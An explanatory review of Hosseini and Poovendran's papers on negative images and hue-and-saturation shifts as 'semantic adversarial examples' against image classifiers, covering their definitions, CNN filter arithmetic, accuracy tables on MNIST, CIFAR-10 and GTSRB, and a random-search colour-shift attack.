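# Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran on Negative Images and Semantic Adversarial Examples

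## The three papers and the idea of a semantic adversarial example

A semantic adversarial example is an altered image that a classifier gets wrong even though people still see the same object in it. The alteration can be large. Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran, at the University of Washington, introduced the term in March 2017. Their first examples were photographic negatives, and a year later they added images with shifted colors. Classifiers that scored high on ordinary images did much worse on both kinds. The researchers argued that a high score on a standard test therefore does not show that a network has learned what objects are.

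Poovendran is a professor of electrical and computer engineering who has worked on wireless network security and adversarial modeling. The University of Washington lists Poovendran as founding director of its Network Security Lab. Hosseini wrote a doctoral thesis under Poovendran, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2019), about attacks on image classifiers and on commercial Google products such as Cloud Vision. Both come from security, and they treat a misclassified image as something an attacker could use as well as evidence about how classifiers learn.

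### Classifiers and their test pictures

A convolutional neural network (CNN) receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a gray picture and three (red, green and blue) for a color one. It slides small filters over the grid, and each filter responds strongly wherever the picture matches its pattern, such as a vertical edge. Later layers apply more filters to those responses. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training makes many passes through a set of labeled pictures, adjusting the numbers inside the filters until the answers agree with the labels.

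Training accuracy is the share of the training pictures that the network labels correctly. It means little alone, since a large network can memorize its whole training set, so researchers also report test accuracy, the share of correct answers on pictures they kept out of training. But the test pictures normally come from the same collection as the training pictures, so test accuracy measures how well the network labels new pictures that are similar to those it was trained on.

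Most of the experiments use three datasets of small images. MNIST has grayscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and validation and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has photographs of 43 kinds of road sign, with 39,209 for training and 12,630 for testing.

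### From one preprint to two workshop papers

The work began with *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*, a three-page preprint dated 20 March 2017. Hosseini and Poovendran (2017) trained networks on MNIST and GTSRB, then tested them on negatives of the training images. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, and they conjectured that such networks memorize the inputs rather than recognize the semantics of objects.

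A revision followed in August, with a milder title and two more authors from the lab, Baicen Xiao and Mayoore Jaiswal. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) switched to negatives of test pictures, added CIFAR-10 and networks of several depths, and asked ten people to sort traffic signs. Accuracy was still far lower on negatives than on regular (untransformed) images, though it was well above chance on CIFAR-10 negatives. They also softened their conjecture, now proposing that current training methods do not effectively train networks to generalize concepts. This version appeared at ICMLA 2017, a machine learning conference held in Cancun that December.

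Two more preprints came out in March 2018. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) moved from negatives to shifted colors. All four authors returned to negatives in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), where they asked whether CNNs rely on shape and what kind of training makes them do so. Both papers appeared in the workshop proceedings of CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference.

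The March 2017 preprint already uses the term "semantic adversarial example" and defines it in words, as a transformed input that semantically represents the same object but that the model does not classify correctly. The term is easily misdated to the 2018 paper, which has it as a title and whose abstract introduces such examples as "a new class of adversarial examples". The 2018 paper added a formula and an attack method that can be adjusted to each picture.

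### Two attacker's problems

The older and more familiar kind of adversarial example involves a tiny change. An attacker takes an image x and adds a perturbation δ, a second grid of numbers so small that people hardly notice it. Write F(x) for the label that the classifier F gives to x. The attacker's problem is then:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change, for example the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. Hosseini and Poovendran take the formula from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) says that a similar definition, which puts a fixed cap on the size of the change, is still often the most widely accepted.

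Hosseini and Poovendran saw a drawback in this for the attacker. However small the perturbation, it is artificial, so defenders can filter it out or train the network to withstand it. And nothing obliges an attacker to keep the change small, so long as people go on seeing the same object. They therefore wrote down a different problem:

find x\* such that Ω(x\*) = Ω(x) and F(x\*) ≠ F(x)

Ω stands for the human vision system. The new image x\* can be any distance from x. A negative, for example, turns a black pixel (0) into a white one (1), the largest change possible for a pixel. There is also nothing left to minimize, so all images that meet both conditions are equally good solutions.

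Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper and coined the term "adversarial example", had also dropped the requirement that changes be small. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, counts a picture of an apple in a mesh bag as one. He defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds, so one can measure a network's error rate on adversarial examples. Hosseini and Poovendran's definition includes only inputs that do cause a mistake, so that rate could only be 100 percent. When they report a network's accuracy on adversarial images, they are using Goodfellow's looser sense.

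### A slip in the formula

Hosseini and Poovendran remark that an ordinary photo the classifier gets wrong is, in this sense, an adversarial example with zero perturbation. The idea is reasonable, but it does not follow from the formula, because setting x\* = x turns the second condition into F(x) ≠ F(x), which is never true.

The condition compares the classifier's labels for the two images but omits the true label. Diochnos and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three versions of the condition. The classifier's label for the changed image may differ from its label for the original ("prediction change"), from the true label of the original ("corrupted instance"), or from the true label of the changed image ("error region"). Hosseini and Poovendran's formula is a prediction-change condition, but their remark requires a true label. *Disentangling Safe and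 Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the error-region condition and does reach their conclusion, since zero is an adversarial perturbation where the classifier is already wrong. The 2017 verbal definition also supports the remark because it includes the phrase "does not classify correctly".

The formula also admits an unwanted case. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a frog as a deer, then labels it correctly after its colors are changed. People still see the same frog, but the classifier's label has changed, so the correctly labeled picture counts as adversarial. *Get Global Guarantees* raises the same puzzle for small perturbations. One remedy is to start only from images that the classifier labels correctly, as the definition in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires. For those images, all three conditions coincide, provided the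 true label stays the same. However, the definition then excludes photos that the classifier mislabels to begin with.

### What can stand in for human vision

Ω is a harder problem, because nobody can compute it. The older formula required the change to be small, and if people cannot see a change, their answer will stay the same, so there is no need to ask them. Without that requirement, something else has to guarantee that Ω(x\*) = Ω(x). *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the error-region condition as "typically not measurable" for much the same reason, since changed images usually come without labels.

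So every experiment needs a stand-in for Ω. The March 2017 preprint assumed that reversing a picture's brightness typically doesn't change how people perceive the object. The August revision supported this with results from the ten volunteers, who did nearly as well on negative traffic signs as on regular ones. For the color shifts of 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran replaced Ω with a rule that each pixel keeps its value, the largest of its red, green and blue components, while its color can vary.

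That rule is only loosely related to what people see. An image could obey it even if every pixel were given its own random color. Hosseini and Poovendran point out that the result would be visibly noisy, which is why they shift all pixels by the same amount. Negatives generally break the rule, because the value of a pixel in a negative is 1 minus the *smallest* of the original three components, and this seldom equals the largest. Negatives were their first example of semantic adversarial images, yet most would fail the test they used for the second.

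It is also unclear whether Ω returns a free description of the picture or a choice from a list, and the two can differ. The volunteers had pictures of the sign classes in front of them, and Hosseini and colleagues specify that the question was which class an image belongs to, not what object it represents. That is a fair match for the network's task, but it is easier than naming whatever one sees.

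The list of classes matters most where color carries meaning. Shifting a banana's hue from yellow to green should make no difference if the classes are kinds of fruit, but it can change the true label if the classes are "ripe" and "unripe", and then the classifier should change its answer too. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses fruit as its example of things that people often define by color. Color may also carry meaning in medicine. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that models for medical images emphasize color, while models for everyday photographs prioritize shape.

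Hosseini and colleagues think the classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are distinct enough that a negative keeps its true label. They concede that this may not hold for datasets with very many closely related classes, such as ImageNet, a large photograph collection that researchers commonly use with 1,000 classes. They give no example, but ImageNet's separate classes for the American black bear and the polar bear are one, because a black bear looks pale in a negative.

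Goodfellow would judge a classifier against correct behavior and leave human perception out of the definition. That resolves the banana case, but someone still has to decide the correct label for a purple horse. The decision is probably easy for most CIFAR-10 pictures. Still, calling an image a semantic adversarial example makes a claim about people as well as about a network, and these papers contain little evidence about people.

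### Shape bias

Hosseini and Poovendran expected people to see past a change of color mainly because of shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by shape rather than by color, size or texture. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones described it in 1988. They showed adults and children aged two and three a small U-shaped object, called it a "dax", and asked which of two other objects was also a dax. People tended to choose the one with the same shape, even if its size or texture was different. This account comes from *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* by van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), who gave a version of the test to a Border Collie and found that the dog at first chose by size.

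In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues reviewed thirty years of such experiments. They consider the effect robust, although the first study was too small by today's standards and the results depend on details of the task.

Hosseini and Poovendran stretch the finding somewhat. They cite the 1988 paper for the claim that people prefer shape to color, but that study tested shape against size and texture. This matters little, since Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, include color among the features that children must disregard in the standard task. A larger problem is that shape bias concerns a person's first guess about which things a new word applies to. Kucker and colleagues report that people rely on shape more for a new category than for one they know well. Recognizing a familiar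 animal in the wrong colors is a different task, so shape bias makes it plausible that people can do this but doesn't establish that they can.

Ritter and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, adapted the dax test for networks. They used Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and sets of three pictures: a probe, an object with the same shape in another color, and an object with the same color in another shape. In one set, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork, and the color match was a silver guitar capo. For each picture, they recorded the features that feed the network's final classification step as a long list of numbers. They then gave the probe the label of the match whose list was closer to the probe's. Shape bias is the fraction of probes given the shape match's label, so 0.5 means no preference.

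Inception's shape bias was 0.68 (34 of 50) on triples from a psychology laboratory, which showed ten groups of objects against five backgrounds each, and 0.97 (29 of 30) on triples from an internet image search, all on white. Ritter and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the image sets, so neither figure describes Inception's shape bias in general. The bias also varied with the random starting point of training. Fifteen copies of the network with different starting points averaged 0.63 on the laboratory pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.05, though their classification accuracy was almost identical.

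Hosseini and colleagues wanted to ask the same question with far more than the 240 pictures in those two sets, and proposed measuring accuracy on negatives. A negative keeps the shape and changes the colors, so a network that relies on shape should still label it correctly. However, this test differs from the triples, where shape competes with color and there are only two possible answers. A negative has no competing object and ten or more possible answers, so a network could choose the shape match in every triple and still mislabel negatives.

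Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, nevertheless cite Hosseini and colleagues as evidence against Ritter's result. When Geirhos and colleagues tested CNNs on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks mostly classified them by texture. Burgert and colleagues object that such a forced choice may show which cue stands out more rather than which one the network depends on, so they removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, kept 80 percent of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76 percent of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures. By this measure, the network depends on shape, but more on the shape of small parts than on the outline of the whole object.

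## Negative images: what networks got wrong and what training repaired

Reversing the brightness of a picture leaves all its edges in place, but a filter in a CNN can respond strongly to an edge and not at all to the same edge in the negative. Hosseini and Poovendran do not show the arithmetic behind this, but it is short.

### What a filter does with a negative

A filter multiplies each pixel in a small patch by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. For a patch x, weights w and bias b, the response is w·x + b. In the negative, every pixel x becomes 1 − x, so the response becomes:

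w·(1 − x) + b = −w·x + Σw + b

Here Σw is the sum of the weights. A two-pixel edge filter with weights (−1, +1) and no bias gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 on a dark pixel beside a light one, (0.1, 0.9). On the negative, (0.9, 0.1), it gives −0.8. Most CNNs then apply a rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so this filter's output on the negative becomes zero even though the edge is still there.

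The Σw term matters when a filter's weights do not sum to zero. The blank background of an MNIST digit has the value 0, so a filter outputs its bias, b, there. In the negative, the background is 1, and the same filter outputs Σw + b over most of the image.

A filter with the opposite weights, (+1, −1), would give 0.8 on the negative, so the network may still detect the edge. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) reports that the early filters of AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, tend to come in such opposite pairs. But the later layers were trained on digits in which the left side of a stroke always activated the same filter in the pair. In the negative, the left side activates the other filter, and ordinary training did not require those layers to respond to both in the same way.

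Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a remedy that fits this account. They replaced the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network with units whose weights sum to zero, which removes the Σw term, and took the absolute value of the response in each color channel, which removes the change of sign. Accuracy on negatives rose from 32.7 to 76.3 percent without training on negatives. Accuracy on regular images fell from 82.8 to 77.5 percent because the new units discard some useful color information.

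### The two sets of results from 2017

For the March 2017 preprint, Hosseini and Poovendran trained a small CNN with two convolutional layers. It correctly labeled 99.20 percent of the MNIST test digits and 95.63 percent of the GTSRB test signs. On negatives of its training images, it correctly labeled 6.68 percent of the digits and 4.39 percent of the signs.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network to the training set. When the alteration could change each pixel by at most 0.05, accuracy on negatives was 6.72 percent for MNIST and 7.07 percent for GTSRB. With a limit of 0.5, the largest they tried, it reached only 16.69 and 13.54 percent. A negative changes a black pixel by 1, well outside the range this training covered.

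Hosseini and Poovendran described these results as random classification. A week later, Clark (2017) told readers of the newsletter Import AI, in *Issue 35*, that deep networks are "unable to classify negative images". The 4.39 percent accuracy on traffic signs is close to guessing, but the 6.68 percent on digits is too low to be guessing. Someone who guesses without looking at the picture will score about 9 percent by always answering 5, the rarest digit in MNIST, and about 11 percent by always answering 1, the most common. Any mixture of guesses will score between those figures. A score below that range means that the networks' answers depend on the picture but tend to avoid the right label.

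A softmax classifier with no hidden layers, the simplest kind, shows how this can happen. It computes a score for each class, s(x) = w·x + b, and picks the class with the highest score. On a negative, the score becomes C − s(x), where C = Σw + 2b is a constant for each class. If these constants were all equal, a negative would reverse the ranking of the classes, moving a correct first choice to last. Hosseini and colleagues later trained such a classifier on regular MNIST digits, and it scored 0 percent accuracy on negatives.

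The August revision used negatives of test pictures and different networks. LeNet-5 is an older CNN for digits, and the MVGG networks are small versions of VGG, a popular design, with the number of layers in the name. Hosseini and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Pictures | Classifier | Regular | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5, with data augmentation | 99.25% | 12.38% |
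| CIFAR-10 | MVGG-5 | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | MVGG-9 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| GTSRB, color | MVGG-8 | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| GTSRB, color | Ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| GTSRB, gray | MVGG-8 | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| GTSRB, gray | Ten people | 98.00% | 96.41% |

None of the networks gave purely random answers on digits or photographs. LeNet-5 recognized some of the negative digits, and its errors were skewed toward the labels 4 and 6. The jump from 6.68 to 34.65 percent on MNIST is unlikely to come from the switch to test pictures, since a network should, if anything, be more accurate on the pictures it was trained on. The change of network or some detail of training is a more likely cause.

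Other people's results also vary widely. In April 2017, a blogger rebuilt the March network from its description and got 47.64 percent on MNIST negatives. The description left out details such as the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so the copy may have differed from the original. The blogger also trained a "robust" version that got 54.97 percent, but this was not a test of adversarial training because the training pictures had random noise added rather than perturbations designed to fool the network. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 29.0 percent on negative digits for a plain CNN trained six times, with a spread of 10.1 points. All these networks scored about 99 percent on regular digits, so the large drop is well confirmed, but no single figure describes how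 well CNNs do on MNIST negatives.

### Augmentation, depth and variety

Data augmentation produced the oddest result in the table. Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored copies of the MNIST digits to the training set, a standard way to help a network generalize. Accuracy on regular digits rose by only four images in 10,000, while accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65 to 12.38 percent. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. They concluded that such augmentation makes a network overfit "semantically" to its training distribution, meaning that it learns more about the usual patterns of dark and light and nothing about the reverse. That may be so, but mirroring is a strange choice for digits, since a mirrored 2 is not a 2 and looks rather like a 5, and they did not test shifts and reflections separately.

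On CIFAR-10, increasing the network's depth from five layers to nine raised accuracy by about six points on regular images and nine on negatives. Hosseini and colleagues took this as a sign that deeper networks capture the important features better.

They attributed the differences between datasets to the variety within each class. CIFAR-10's birds come in many colors, so a network must learn to partly ignore color. Pictures of the same traffic sign look much alike, and the GTSRB networks did far worse on negatives. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in number of classes and type of image, and no experiment in the 2017 paper varied color diversity alone. Converting the signs to gray made almost no difference. The gray network could not rely on hue, so its failure must come from the reversal of light and dark.

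Hosseini and colleagues also trained networks only on negatives. These networks learned to recognize negatives but did poorly on regular images. This shows that a network does badly on whichever kind of image was missing from its training, and not simply because negatives are harder to recognize.

### How people did on the same signs

People had far less trouble with negative images than the networks did. Hosseini and colleagues asked ten people to classify a mixture of regular and negative signs, in color and in gray, without telling them that some would be negatives. Their accuracy fell by 1.17 points on color signs and 1.59 points on gray ones, while the networks lost about 86 points on both.

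The volunteers had reference pictures and could look for the sign that matched best, but a CNN has no such pictures to consult when it classifies a new image. Hosseini and colleagues give the examples of a bare diamond, an upside-down triangle and an octagon. Each shape fits only one class of sign, so a person can pick the right class without color. They suggest that Matching Networks, which label a picture by comparing it with a few labeled examples, might be able to do the same.

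The test provides little evidence about other kinds of pictures, since nobody in the study sorted negative photographs or digits. Designers give road signs distinctive shapes and symbols so that drivers can tell them apart quickly, whereas CIFAR-10 photographs are blurry and only 32 by 32 pixels. The paper also does not report how many pictures each person saw, so it is hard to judge how precise a one-point difference is.

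### Does failing on negatives show memorization?

In their 2017 papers, Hosseini and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between networks and people. Large networks can memorize their training sets, and their answers tend to stay the same when a picture changes slightly at random. Most test pictures also lie close to some training picture of the same class. A network could therefore score well on the test by matching each new picture to similar training pictures, without learning the structure of the objects. This method fails on negatives because their pixel values are far from those of the originals. They conclude that test accuracy alone can be misleading.

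The conclusion is better supported than the memorization explanation. A network's ability to memorize its training set does not show that it normally relies on memorization. Failure on negatives does not show this either, because a network that had only stored its training pictures would fail, but so would one that had learned a good general description of a digit as light strokes on a dark background. The filter arithmetic applies to both networks. The second would have learned something real about digits, though less than people know about them.

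The wording softened from networks that "cannot recognize the semantics of the objects" in the March version to ones that "perform poorly in recognizing the semantics" in the August version. A better test would be to change the training and see whether the networks still fail.

### Three networks with the same test score

In their 2018 paper on shape bias, Hosseini and colleagues trained a small VGG network with six convolutional layers in three ways: on regular images only, on regular images and correctly labeled negatives, and on regular images and deliberately mislabeled negatives. They gave each mislabeled negative the label of the next class, so the negative of a 3 was labeled a 4 and the negative of an automobile was labeled a bird. They averaged the results over five runs.

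| Training set | MNIST regular | MNIST negative | CIFAR-10 regular | CIFAR-10 negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular images only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Plus negatives, correct labels | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Plus negatives, shifted labels | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

The negative columns count only the true label as correct. The network in the last row got 99.5 percent on MNIST negatives and 75.7 percent on CIFAR-10 negatives when scored by the shifted labels. So it had learned the labeling in its training set, including a rule for negatives that no person would think of.

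All three networks score 99.5 percent on the ordinary MNIST test, so that score does not predict how they will classify negatives. This supports the warning about test accuracy without assuming anything about memorization. It also led Hosseini and colleagues to say that CNNs do not display shape bias "by design", meaning that nothing in the architecture forces a network to use shape alone. This is compatible with the preference for shape that Ritter and colleagues had found in a trained network, since such a preference can come from training.

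### Learning from nine digits and testing on the tenth

Training on negatives of every class shows only that a network can learn to recognize negatives when it has examples from each class. For a harder test, Hosseini and colleagues trained a network on regular pictures of all ten digits but negatives of only nine, then tested it on negatives of the tenth. They repeated this, leaving out each digit in turn, and averaged the results.

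Accuracy was 97.7 percent with batch normalization and 0 percent without it. The same design gave 75.8 and 15.6 percent, respectively, on CIFAR-10. L2 regularization and dropout made no difference to generalization.

A score of 0 percent probably reflects a shortcut rather than a complete failure to learn. In training, only nine of the ten digits appeared on a bright background, so a network could fit every picture while ruling out the tenth digit whenever the background was bright. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, found this kind of shortcut in networks trained on faces. When they transformed the training pictures of only a few people, for example by blurring them or reversing their contrast, the network tended to mistake transformed pictures of anyone else for those few. When they transformed pictures of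 more people, it generalized better to the rest. Hosseini and colleagues similarly got better results when they drew 10,000 negatives from eight digits rather than four.

Batch normalization evidently steers the network away from the shortcut, but how it does so is less clear. The technique subtracts the batch average from each filter's responses and divides by their standard deviation. Hosseini and colleagues say it helps because it reduces shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs. The filter formula suggests a more specific effect, that in a batch containing only negatives, subtracting the average would cancel the constant Σw + b and leave only the change of sign. But networks normally use averages stored from training during testing, and the paper does not report which averages it used.

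Two layers can handle the change of sign. If one filter gives 0.8 on an edge and its opposite gives −0.8, the rectifier turns these into 0.8 and 0. On the negative they become 0 and 0.8, so a filter in the next layer that adds the two gives 0.8 both times. This fits what Hosseini and colleagues saw when they trained a network on negatives of the digits 0 to 8 and then showed it a 9. The outputs of its second convolutional layer were already much the same for the regular and negative 9. Networks without convolutional layers scored 0 percent on the missing digit, even with batch normalization.

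The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks. The network labeled 75.8 percent of the negatives correctly, but these were made from *training* pictures, whose regular versions it labeled with 100 percent accuracy. Reversing the pictures therefore still made it get about a quarter of them wrong. The 79.7 percent it scored on regular test images is not a fair comparison, because those are different pictures.

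### Borrowing the lesson from letters

Training on negative letters also taught a network to recognize negative digits. Hosseini and colleagues combined MNIST with notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces, and trained a network on regular digits, regular letters and negative letters, with 20 labels in all. It labeled 99.8 percent of negative digits correctly without having trained on any, compared with 29.1 percent for a network trained without the letters. The method worked equally well when letters and digits shared the same ten labels, so that A and 0, for example, had the same one.

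With only 10 to 100 negative letters in the training set, accuracy on negative digits fell to 0 percent. The shortcut would explain this too, since every negative in training was a letter and the network could learn to classify all negatives as letters. With 10,000 regular and negative letters, accuracy rose back to 99 percent.

Training on letters first also helped. A network trained for 100 passes on regular and negative letters, then for 100 on regular digits only, reached 95.4 percent accuracy on negative digits. When the negative letters had shifted labels, accuracy was about 30 percent, no better than starting from scratch.

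Hosseini and colleagues then used images of random noise with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. Adding noise images and their negatives to MNIST did not improve accuracy on negative digits, which stayed at about 30 percent. A network that had learned from letters to handle negatives scored 10 percent, chance level, on the negatives of noise images it had memorized, while similar training with letters raised accuracy on negative digits to 99.8 percent. If the network had merely memorized the digits too, its accuracy on their negatives should have been as low as on those of the noise. This is the best evidence in the three papers against the group's original conjecture.

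### From "cannot" to "can, if"

The 2018 paper concludes that CNNs can learn to classify objects by shape if they have batch normalization and either a suitable starting point or suitably augmented data. This differs greatly from the March 2017 claim that networks do not recognize negatives.

How far this ability extends depends on the transformation. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ran a similar experiment with rotation, training networks on MNIST digits turned to eight angles but leaving out the upright position of one digit. Three types of network, including a CNN, did much worse on the missing position than on ordinary test pictures. More than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more closely spaced angles did. Zaidi and colleagues likewise found that rotation carried over to new classes much less than color changes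 or filtering did. Reversing brightness may be a relatively easy case, because it leaves every part of the object in place and a pair of filters can undo it.

Real datasets may also be less helpful than the case of nine classes out of ten. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied datasets where a few classes have many examples and most have few. Networks were much less consistent on the small classes under changes such as lighting, even when rebalanced training gave those classes more weight.

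Hosseini and colleagues also overstate their result when they call their networks "invariant to color". They had shown only that the networks could handle one change, the reversal of every pixel. Le and Kayal trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with shifted colors, and it then lost only 2.3 percent of its regular accuracy on such pictures but still lost 37.7 percent on negatives.

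## Shifting hue and saturation to fool a classifier

Hosseini and Poovendran gave two reasons for turning from negatives to color shifts. The first was that a picture has only one negative, so an attacker has nothing else to try if a classifier labels it correctly, whereas color shifts can be adjusted to each picture. The second was that people find negatives harder to recognize than pictures in the wrong colors. For this they cite a 1972 study of faces, which are not a class in any of their datasets. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, had already made a similar objection to the work on negatives, citing research in which people had considerably more trouble with negatives than with the originals when the pictures contained broad areas of light and dark.

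### Moving every pixel by the same amount

Hosseini and Poovendran convert each pixel from red, green and blue (RGB) to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Value, V, is the largest of the three RGB components. Saturation, S, is (largest − smallest) / largest, so a gray pixel has S = 0 and a pure color has S = 1. Hue, H, is a position on the color wheel, which runs from red at 0 through green at 1/3 and blue at 2/3 back to red at 1.

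Their rule that every pixel keeps its value rests on the idea that value carries the structure of the object, while hue and saturation carry its color. To avoid visible noise, they use just two numbers for the whole picture, a hue shift δH and a saturation shift δS. The attacker's problem becomes:

minimize |δS| subject to

H\* = (H + δH) mod 1

S\* = clip(S + δS, 0, 1)

V\* = V

F(x\*) ≠ F(x)

The first three conditions apply to every pixel, and the last requires the classifier's label to change. "Mod 1" drops the whole-number part, so a hue of 0.9 shifted by 0.3 becomes 0.2. "Clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A large decrease in saturation turns a picture gray and a large increase makes it garish, so Hosseini and Poovendran prefer a small δS. They set no such preference for the hue shift.

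A red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has H = 0, S = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75 and V = 0.8. With δH = 1/3 and δS = −0.25, its hue becomes 1/3 and its saturation 0.5, while its value stays at 0.8. The smallest component of the new color is V × (1 − S) = 0.4, so the pixel becomes (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), a soft green.

Because all pixels shift together, similar colors usually stay similar, and a smooth area such as a clear sky stays smooth. Near-grays are an exception that the paper does not discuss. The pixels (0.50, 0.49, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.49) look alike, but their hues are 0 and 1/3, so raising the saturation of both by 0.5 gives a dull red (0.50, 0.24, 0.24) and a dull green (0.24, 0.50, 0.24). Faint noise in a picture of a gray road could therefore become colored specks, which is another reason to keep δS small.

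### Value is not perceived brightness

Hosseini and Poovendran equate value with brightness and treat it as the part of the picture that holds the object's structure. The red pixel shows a problem with this. People are more sensitive to green light than to red or blue, and the usual formula for relative luminance takes this into account. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives it as:

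L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

When the pixel turns green, its value stays at 0.8, but its luminance rises from 0.33 to 0.69 if its numbers represent amounts of light. Image files normally store encoded numbers instead. With the decoding that the W3C definition requires, luminance roughly triples, from 0.15 to 0.47.

Such changes can swap light and dark. A shape of the same red on a mid-gray background (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is darker than its surroundings, with a luminance of 0.33 against 0.50. Shifting only the hue by 1/3 does not change the gray but turns the shape into (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), with a luminance of 0.63. The outline remains, but its contrast is reversed, as in a negative. Color-shifted images may therefore keep some of what makes negatives hard for people to recognize.

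An outline may also not appear in the value channel at all. If the red shape lies on a green background of (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), V is 0.8 everywhere. A saturation shift of −0.75 then turns every pixel into (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), and the shape disappears without breaking the rule. This is an extreme case, since photographs are rarely so uniform in value, but it shows that following the rule does not guarantee that people will see the same object.

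Hosseini and Poovendran print examples and say the object is recognizable in all of them, but they report no test with people. *SCOOTER*, a 2025 framework for judging such images, later supplied one. It describes their method as the first color-based attack without a limit on the size of the change.

### A search of up to a thousand tries

To find a shift that works, Hosseini and Poovendran use a random search. It does not need the classifier's weights, only its label for each picture it receives. For a picture x and a maximum of N tries, with i counting from 0 to N − 1, each try has four steps:

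1. Draw δH at random from 0 to 1, with every hue shift equally likely.
2. Draw δS at random from −i/N to i/N.
3. Shift all the pixels and submit the new picture to the classifier.
4. Stop if the label differs from the label for x. Otherwise, go on to the next try.

They set N to 1,000. On the first try, i is 0, so only the hue changes. On try 101, saturation can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, and on the last try by almost 1. If no try changes the label, the search returns nothing.

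This procedure favors small saturation shifts but does not find the smallest one. It stops at the first success, even if another hue would have worked with a smaller saturation shift. A late try can also draw a very small δS by chance.

The search requires more access than the group's 2017 attack, in which the attacker sent the classifier a negative and had no other access to it. Here the attacker must be able to submit many versions of a picture and read the label each time. Many online services would allow this, but an attacker who gets only one chance, for example with a printed sign, would have to either choose a shift without feedback or practice on a different network. The paper doesn't test whether shifts found on one network also fool another.

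### The results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran ran the search against three networks. The first was a pretrained VGG16, a 16-layer version of the VGG design. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT had trained the second to withstand small perturbations. The third was a VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran had trained on both regular and color-shifted images.

| Network | Accuracy on regular images | Accuracy after the search |
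|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained with color shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 8.6 percent for the second network, but its table and results section give 8.4. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

Many of the wrong labels are far from the true class. In the printed examples, VGG16 labeled an airplane as a dog and a frog as a ship. It labeled the same horse as a bird, a cat or a frog, depending on the color shift.

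They also tried a targeted attack on VGG16, in which the search must produce a particular wrong label instead of any wrong label. It succeeded 35.4 percent of the time on pictures the network had originally labeled correctly, a high rate for a search that varies only two numbers. Each CIFAR-10 picture has nine possible wrong labels, and 35.4 percent of nine is about 3.2, so they say color shifts can move a picture into more than three other classes on average.

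### One shift or the worst of a thousand

A picture counts as a failure if any of up to 1,000 color shifts changes its label, so the drop in accuracy from 93.6 to 5.7 percent does not mean that VGG16 mislabels 94 percent of pictures in unusual colors. The first try, a random shift in hue alone, fooled the network on just over 14 percent of images. This implies that a single random hue shift lowers accuracy moderately, to about 80 percent.

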